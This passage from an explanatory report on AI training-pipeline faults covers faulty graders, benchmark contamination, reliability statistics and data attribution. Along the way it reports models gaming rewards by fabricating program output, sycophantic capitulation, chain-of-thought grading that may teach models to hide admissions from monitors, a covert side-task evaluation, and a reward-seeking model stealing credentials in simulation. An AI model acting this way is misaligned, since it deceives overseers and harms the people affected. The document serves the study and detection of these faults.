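Models rewarded for the word "Certainly" opened their answers with it and mostly went on to do the sum properly. But once nearly every answer passed, all the answers in a group had the same score and an advantage of zero, so the models stopped improving. Models rewarded for "python" learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up its output, so the reward for one word had taught them a bad way of producing the whole answer.

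To predict which phrases would do harm, Egashira and colleagues calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would get from a perfect grader. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases. Rewarding "to the result", a common phrase with a positive value, held accuracy at about 68%. Rewarding "reason step by", an equally common phrase with a negative value, reduced accuracy to 2% because the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar negative value but initially appeared in only 5.9% of answers, about half as many as "reason step by". Good answers without the phrase became dominant before the phrase could become common, and accuracy reached 89%.

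The grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well training went. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right number instead of both, it made fewer errors at first, but training went worse, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low. In another experiment, the grader passed wrong answers that contained the word "python". This did no harm to a model that never wrote the word, and it did little harm when the grader passed only half of those answers.

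False negatives that depended on an answer's style did much less damage, because a model can learn to avoid the penalized style and still answer correctly. When the grader marked every English answer wrong, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

These experiments used simple arithmetic and deliberately crude errors, but similar problems occur with real graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model grader that too readily rewarded phrases that introduce reasoning. After a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another such grader, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

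Some consistent errors do little harm because the model does not learn to exploit them. In one experiment in the survey, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The errors did not become more common over 800 training steps.

A rising test score is weak evidence that a grader works. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have already seen many of the test questions, since it could often complete them from the first 60% of their text. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence on noisy graders is narrower than the number of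 studies suggests.

### OpenAI's goblins

A style can also earn extra reward without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several generations of models. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

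Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. They were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an option that instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as a response without that personality.

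The Nerdy instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but the signal rewarded them as a sign of playfulness.

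OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also grew without them. A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the log-odds of writing "goblin" are b + cz, where z is 1 with the Nerdy instructions and 0 without them. Every rewarded example has z = 1, so each training step raises b and c by the same amount. Because b applies to every conversation, the habit also grows without the instructions, roughly quadrupling in Nerdy answers by the time it has doubled elsewhere. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, so the real model seems to have separated the conditions even less than the two-weight model does.

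The habit then returned through the training data. OpenAI reuses some model-written answers as fine-tuning examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such examples starts with the habit and may pass it on through its own answers. This loop made rare words more common, unlike model collapse, in which rare material disappears over generations.

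OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The mentions of goblins did little harm and were easy to count. If the reward had favoured a more confident tone or a slightly wrong way of citing sources, the same process could have spread that habit through several models, and there would have been no obvious word to search for.

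### Graders with access to private reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. For this monitoring to work, the training reward should not depend on the reasoning. If a grader marks a model down for writing in its reasoning that it is guessing, the model may learn to keep guessing but leave that out.

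In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, that code included preference models, which score how good an answer is. The error was limited to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

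Similar incidents had happened before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a separate error near the end of Opus 4.6's training, which exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, also mentions exposure in the earlier Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid it. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that a few hours' work could have revealed the larger error during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, since even a modest random sample of grader inputs would probably have included an example.

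Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. The model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a side task undetected, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time with long chains of thought, up from about 0% for earlier models. The exposed reasoning might have contributed to this rise, but so might the model's greater general ability. A comparison with Opus 4.6 cannot cleanly isolate the error's effect, because the same error affected that model's training.

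In its article on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later built a system to detect automatically when graders have access to a model's chain of thought. It ran the system on past training and found that some graders for its recent models had also had this access, which it had not noticed during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of these models.

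OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

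Redwood, which saw a draft and discussed it with OpenAI, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's measurements to detect. OpenAI compared graders that had access to the reasoning with graders that did not, but even two graders without access may disagree a few per cent of the time if their instructions differ slightly. The comparison could therefore miss an effect on 1% of scores.

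The review describes a hypothetical model that mentions harmful goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that penalizes it only in those episodes. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so OpenAI's measure would not change. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

The main question is how much training it takes to change a rare habit. In the example, the pressure would fall on 1.5% × 0.1% of episodes, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, which makes its example look somewhat stronger than it is. Redwood argues that OpenAI's training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction could exceed most published experiments on the subject in size. OpenAI ran its own experiments and, in all but one, graded the reasoning in more samples than it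 had when training any affected model. The properties it measured did not change. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but would like to see the same experiments on rare admissions of bad intent, which might change at a different speed.

Redwood also suspects that ordinary training does more to make reasoning uninformative than these accidents did. Rewarding a model's answers can also change the style of its reasoning, much as the Nerdy reward changed answers outside the Nerdy condition. Later models can then inherit that style when they are fine-tuned on earlier models' output. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier Claude models, and that those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

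Rewarding a model for cheating can affect its behavior more widely than rewarding a verbal habit. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit flawed coding tasks in Anthropic's training also began to misbehave in other ways, according to Golechha, Black and Bloom. In a larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model on 80 sets of exploitable tasks. In simulations, the model then stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems when doing so would raise its score.

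## Why tests miss these faults, and how reliability is measured

The battery classifier, the pneumonia network and OpenAI's sycophantic update all did well in testing because each test had the same weakness as the training.

### Tests from the same pipeline

Engineers usually make a held-out test set by collecting and labelling one pool of examples and setting part of it aside at random. Testing on that part shows whether the model generalises beyond its training examples, but it cannot show whether the pool itself is sound, because the training and test examples have the same gaps and went through the same labellers and curation code.

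Two sums make the difference clear. Divide the inputs into kinds, and let uⱼ be the share of kind j in real use and fⱼ the probability that the system fails on it. The probability of failure per use is

q = Σ uⱼfⱼ.

The test set estimates something else:

q_test = Σ sⱼdⱼ,

where sⱼ is the share of kind j in the test set and dⱼ is the probability that the model's answer differs from the test label. If nobody photographed a swollen phone pack, its sⱼ is zero, and the classifier can fail on every one without affecting the test score. For lithium AA cells, the share is right but the labels are wrong, so dⱼ is 0 while fⱼ is 1. Leakage, such as a red sticker on every lithium cell in the photographs, makes dⱼ too small for many kinds of battery at once.

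A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of q_test but does not bring q_test closer to q. A test on data from another source can give a very different result, as it did for the document classifiers that Larson and Leach retrained on corrected labels.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on public text, and many tests are public, so the training data may include a test's questions and sometimes its answers. This form of data leakage, called contamination, can happen even if the developers perfectly separate their own training and test data.

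SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, is a well-documented case. In each task, a model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a repair, and hidden tests check it. Because the projects are open source, the original human repairs are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

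Recalling a repair shows that a model saw it in training, but not how much this raised its score. The best evidence of the effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the parameter was added in a later version of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months. Contamination may not explain all 31 successes, since a good programmer might guess some missing details, but it could account for a large part of a rise of that size.

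OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, for example because their tests reject correct repairs or accept incomplete ones. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks, even if the model passed every sound one.

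### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that a test has none of these problems and the system passes all n trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ, as it was for n calls in service. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the same claim would take about 47,000 trials. The battery plant's belt carries 30,000 batteries in 15 hours, but establishing what each one really is would take 500 hours at a minute per battery.

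The calculation also depends on several assumptions, and pipeline faults break most of them:

| Assumption | What breaks it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The trials have the same mix of cases as real use | A gap in collection, a shortcut that works only in the collected data, or a change in the world | The bound says nothing about the missing cases |
| The tester recognises every failure | Wrong labels or a faulty grader, shared with training | Some failures count as successes |
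| The trials are independent | Near-copies, such as 20 photographs of each battery | 10,000 photographs count as 500 trials, and the bound is 0.6% instead of 0.03% |
| The trials contain no extra help | Leakage or contamination | Success in the test does not carry over to use |
| The inputs look as they do in service | Training-serving skew | The bound covers stored records but not live inputs |
| The tested model is the one in use | Retraining | The bound describes the old model |

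At the battery plant, 30,000 test photographs would include about 75 lithium AA cells. The classifier would classify all 75 as alkaline, matching the incorrect test labels, so the engineers would report no failures and a failure rate below 0.01%. The real rate from this fault alone is 0.25%, which is 25 times that limit.

Choosing a model by its test results weakens the bound too. Suppose engineers train 20 versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 3/n. Each has a 5% chance of passing n trials without a failure. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the engineers will probably release that one. Testing the chosen version again on fresh examples avoids the problem. The new result still applies only to that version, since models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently in use.

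A silent bug in the training program can occur without breaking any of these assumptions. The test can then measure the damaged model's failure rate correctly, but the engineers do not know what the rate would have been without the bug.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not show that software was this reliable.

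Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

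They also considered whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. At ten inputs a second, the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for a further time t, after running for t₀ without failing, is

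t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. The observer needs a billion hours of evidence, or a strong belief from some other source, to give even odds of a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini looked at several such sources, including the developers' record on earlier projects. If a method has produced ten good systems out of ten, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one will also be good is 11/12, which is encouraging but far too low for an aircraft.

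Neither argument rules out measuring more modest reliability, which is all that many AI systems need. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Butler and Finelli describe an exception in which a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second. Testers could then expect to reach the one-in-a-billion level in about 1.3 years.

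Many learned systems come closer to this exception than a flight computer does, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For a learned system, this usually means comparing the answer with a label, so a fast computer helps little if the labels are scarce or wrong.

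### Average accuracy and consistency

Most tests give a system one attempt at each task and report the average. Someone who uses a system for the same job every day also needs to know how often it succeeds every time. Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all of them do. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

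pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, at least one attempt almost always succeeds, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time.

This assumes that every task is equally hard. If a system instead always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%, its average is still 90%, but all eight attempts succeed on 90% of tasks. Real systems fall between these extremes. If repeated attempts at the same task are independent, 43% is the lowest possible rate of success on all eight attempts for a 90% average, because variation between tasks can only raise it.

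Retrying a task can correct the first system's failures if someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. Retrying doesn't help the second system, but an operator who knows which tasks it fails can give those to a person. The battery classifier is like the second system because it gives the same wrong answer for lithium AA cells every time, so a test that only checked whether answers change would miss this fault.

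### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of AI agents along four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness is how accurate the agent is when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request, compared with its accuracy under normal conditions. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which they define narrowly, depends on how often the agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm this could do.

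The researchers calculated 12 metrics for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. They also tried five rewordings of each task and introduced tool errors with a probability of 20%.

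Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they did not become noticeably better at identifying their wrong answers. Most models handled tool errors and changed formats well, but many remained sensitive to a reworded request. Outcomes still varied from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

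This does not mean that agents fail as often as they did two years earlier. Most of the metrics deliberately leave accuracy out. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)².

An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds on one run in five scores 0.36, as does one that succeeds on four in five, even though the second fails a quarter as often and is far more reliable under the classical definition. The study found that the remaining failures are still hard to anticipate, which matters most when nobody checks the agent's work.

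The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one way of running the agent on each. A language model judged the safety violations, and several stronger models have appeared since the study. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. With all 50, the agents looked more overconfident, partly because the answer key marked some correct and confident answers wrong. Wrong labels can therefore distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy.

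### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on questions that are easy for most people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers.

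The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They got all 16 answers right for an average of 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded in every family, so the models could usually do the kind of task they sometimes failed.

Small differences in accuracy on single attempts became large differences on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on whole families. Refusals explain a little of this, since the researchers counted them as failures.

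GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently over all the questions, the second figure would have been only 70% (0.978¹⁶). It was higher because the model failed a few questions nearly every time and rarely failed the rest. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half to questions it sometimes got right.

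Different models often failed the same questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three together accounted for 11. Asking a second model would have been a poor safeguard there.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed it, so the exam concentrates on weak spots and its results are not failure rates for everyday use. The results also do not show that people would do better under the same rule. People working without tools answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time on one attempt, which is below the best models' score, and nobody asked them to answer all four questions four times.

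### Failures in the field

Unlike test data, data from systems in service reflect the real mix of cases, but they are scarce. Zheng and colleagues explain that companies treat failure data as confidential, university researchers often have no comparable systems to test, and the public datasets are scattered across disciplines that use different terms. They set up DR-AIR, a public repository of AI reliability data, to bring such datasets together. The data they review include disengagements of self-driving cars, perception errors in a driving simulator, and the times at which altered images fooled a classifier.

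To model repeated failures such as disengagements, statisticians often use a non-homogeneous Poisson process. Failures arrive at a rate λ(t) that may change with time or distance, and the expected number between a and b is the integral of λ(t) from a to b. To compare cars or companies, they write the rate for car i as

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) exp(βxᵢ),

where λ₀(t) is a rate common to all cars, xᵢ describes something about the car, such as which company runs it, and β is the size of its effect. If x is 1 for one company and 0 for another, β = 0.7 means that the first company's cars disengage about twice as often under otherwise equal conditions. The equation cannot correct for conditions that nobody recorded. A company that tests on harder streets may look worse for that reason alone.

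When developers fix faults as they find them, λ(t) should fall. Reliability growth models describe this fall. In a simple one, the expected number of failures by time t is atᵇ, and reliability improves if b is less than 1. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in testing of a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 units after 130. Fitting this model to those two estimates gives b ≈ 0.48, so the total number of failures grew roughly with the square root of testing time.

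Progress of this kind keeps slowing. In that example, reaching the last figure took nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching the first, but the mean time to failure was less than four times as long. Faults with common triggers show up early, which leaves the ones with rare triggers. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A learned system with rare gaps in its training data should show a similar pattern, with the added difficulty that many of its failures raise no alarm.

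### When the system keeps changing

Growth models usually assume that each repair removes a fault and adds none, or that setbacks from bad repairs average out. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time and watch for failures caused by the repair. In other branches of engineering, designers can improve one weak part, test it separately and leave the rest alone. Retraining can change every weight in an AI model, so it leaves no separate part to test.

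Suppose the battery plant retrains its classifier every week and tests each version on 3,000 new batteries. After ten weeks, it has run 30,000 trials without a failure. The bound of 3/30,000, or 0.01%, applies only to the average failure rate of the ten versions. Nine of them could be perfect while the newest fails on 0.1% of batteries, and there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The plant has only 3,000 trials of the version now on the belt, so its bound for that version is 0.1%, unless it has good reason to think the versions behave alike.

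A small update may well leave most behaviour unchanged, so the older results may still have some value. But the plant cannot assume this just because the two versions have similar test scores. Butler and Finelli observe that measuring a failure probability takes even more testing when it varies over time.

Large online services change continually for other reasons too. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025) analyses three years of incidents in services with billions of users. It finds traditional one-parameter growth models inadequate, because developers keep adding and removing defects and releases cause outages. Among the 55 standard distributions it compares, the two that best fit the outage counts each have two parameters. A good fit helps a company plan for bad weeks, but it does not explain what caused them. People had to read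 the reports written after each incident to sort the outages by cause.

The other measures have the same limitation. Hong and colleagues cite an analysis that found that software issues were the most common reason for disengagements in California, but a category that broad could include a programming error, a wrong label and a street missing from the training data. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers in their exam, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. That classification describes the error without identifying its cause. A model may miscount overlapping keys because its training pictures rarely showed any, because people labelled such pictures carelessly, or because its design loses fine detail, and all three would produce the same score.

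## Finding and repairing pipeline faults

Tracing a failure to its cause usually means going back to the data, and the cheapest time to check those is before training.

### Checks before training

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that training data should be treated as carefully as algorithms, because errors in the input can cancel all the gains from a better algorithm. The usual first check compares each field with the type and range in its schema. According to the reference pages for TensorFlow's data validation library, any value above 1 is an anomaly if the schema describes the field as true-or-false and the data store it as whole numbers. At the battery plant, a limit of 500 on the weight field would have caught the scale's switch to milligrams when the first AA cell was weighed.

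However, someone has to write the schema. *Deequ*, a paper on Amazon's data-checking library, notes that many data sources have no built-in quality checks and often no schema.

Range checks also miss values that are individually plausible but collectively wrong, so engineers compare whole distributions. Suppose phone packs made up 10% of the batteries in last year's photographs and 10.2% in this year's. With n photographs in each set and an average share p, a standard test divides the difference by its expected random variation:

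z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

A z value beyond about ±2 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 2,000 photographs in each set, z has a magnitude of 0.2, which is no cause for concern. With a million in each, it is 4.7, which chance would produce about three times in a million. The test correctly detects that the share has changed, but a change of 0.2 points is probably too small to matter for the classifier. On very large datasets, almost every comparison raises an alarm of this kind. Testing many fields adds more alarms. With 200 fields tested daily at a 5% threshold, engineers can expect ten a day even if nothing has changed.

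A limit on the size of the difference works better, such as an alarm when any category's share changes by more than one percentage point. But lithium AA cells are only 0.25% of batteries, so they could disappear from the dataset without triggering the alarm, as they did when a program removed near-duplicates. Rare categories that matter for safety need their own minimum counts.

### Versions and records of origin

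When an alarm goes off, engineers need to know which data the model was trained on. Versioning means keeping every dataset used to train a model, or what is needed to rebuild it, together with the code, settings and random seed. Engineers can check whether two datasets are the same by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes.

Provenance records go further and list where each example came from, who or what labelled it, and which filters it passed. With these, the battery plant could retrieve every AA cell that one labelling team had handled, instead of inspecting the whole collection. At 100 bytes per document, records for ten billion documents take up only a terabyte. They are much harder to add later, because a join or a filter may already have discarded the information.

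### How many examples to inspect

Some faults are obvious to anyone who looks at an affected example, so checking a random sample is a good way to find them. If a fault affects a share p of examples, the probability that n random samples include no affected examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic's accidental grading of private reasoning affected about 8% of training episodes, so the probability of missing it in 100 random samples would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If a fault affects only 0.01% of episodes, 100 samples will miss it 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 30,000 samples.

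Knowing where to look reduces the number of samples needed. If all the faulty episodes in the rarer case fall in the last hundredth of training, they make up 1% of that stretch, and 300 samples from it are enough. Similarly, if a fault affects every episode of one rare task out of 1,000, sampling one episode from each task will include a faulty one.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises the fault on sight. If the inspector notices only one faulty example in ten, the chance of missing the 8% fault in 100 samples rises from 1 in 4,000 to 45%. An inspector who doesn't know that graders shouldn't have access to a model's reasoning could read a hundred grader inputs and find nothing odd.

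### Changing what should not matter

An intervention test needs less judgement. Like the test that exposes a training bug by changing the number of processors, it changes something that should not affect the result. To test whether private reasoning reaches a grader, engineers can replace the reasoning in each episode with reasoning from another, keep the answer the same and grade the episode again. If the grader always gives identical inputs the same score, one changed score proves that the reasoning reached the grader.

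Many graders are less consistent than that. Suppose a pass/fail grader contradicts itself on 3% of repeat gradings when the reasoning is unchanged and 5% when it has changed. Engineers would need about 1,500 episodes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program can do all of this, so even 30,000 episodes may take less effort than carefully reading 100. The choice of replacement text matters because a grader that penalises only admissions of guessing will pass the test unless some of the swapped text contains one.

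The opposite test changes something that should affect the answer. At the battery plant, an engineer could edit a photograph of an AA cell so that the wrapper reads "lithium" instead of "alkaline". Because the classifier relies on shape, its answer would stay the same. This would reveal the fault without any correctly labelled data, but only if the engineer thinks to test the wrapper.

### Comparing checkpoints and swapping data

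Once engineers know what a model does wrong, they can look for the training stage where it started by testing checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during and between stages. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, a language model whose data and checkpoints are public. They asked each checkpoint 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answer in eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it did so 32% of the time, and later reinforcement learning hardly changed that rate.

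DPO trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. About half the pairs had come from a judge that compared answers from many models. In nearly all the rest, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size. Blank and colleagues retrained on each part separately. Training on the judged pairs produced less than half of the increase in how often the model gave in to such challenges, while training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the Qwen pairs brought the rate down to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the trained model had learned that difference.

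Reading the data would not have revealed this. Only 11 examples in the whole dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. The chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. The useful clue was which model had written each answer, and identifying it requires provenance records. The published data for Tülu 3, another open model, did not identify which models wrote the answers, so Blank and colleagues could not calculate how sycophantic those models were on average.

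Comparing checkpoints can also point to particular examples. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied an earlier OLMo model that had begun to comply with dangerous requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. This fault, too, appeared between fine-tuning and DPO. The method averages the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and takes the difference between the two checkpoints as a direction, v. For each training pair, it takes the difference between the chosen and rejected answers as another direction, d, and ranks the pairs by

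cos(v, d) = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖).

Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. The method cost less than a tenth as much as the alternatives tested.

OpenAI has used a related approach to find internal features behind unwanted behaviour. Many of the top 100 features its method selected could steer a misaligned model back towards good behaviour or make an aligned model misbehave. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it only locates the fault within the model and doesn't identify the data that caused it.

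### Influence estimates

Influence estimates answer a more specific question: how would one output change if a certain training example had been missing? A training step on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, this changes the loss on some other text q by

−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes q more likely. Influence functions, a more careful version of this idea, also account for how the loss curves:

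I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

H is the Hessian, a table of how fast the gradient changes in each direction. Apart from a constant factor, I(z, q) estimates how much the loss on q would rise if developers removed z and retrained. For the battery classifier, q could be a lithium AA cell with the answer "alkaline", and mislabelled AA cells should fill the top of the list. A person would still have to read the wrappers on those cells to see what was wrong.

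The Hessian of a model with 4 billion weights has 16 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it, and the approximations are often poor. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by working backwards through every step of the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the data, and predicted the loss on test questions. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while two leading approximations did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when more of the data was removed.

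To explain one output, the exact method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Fifty wrong answers would therefore take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes by tracing weighted combinations of outputs and estimating the result for each output from these. They tested this on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, so its value for large models is unproven.

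### How well the estimates find the right examples

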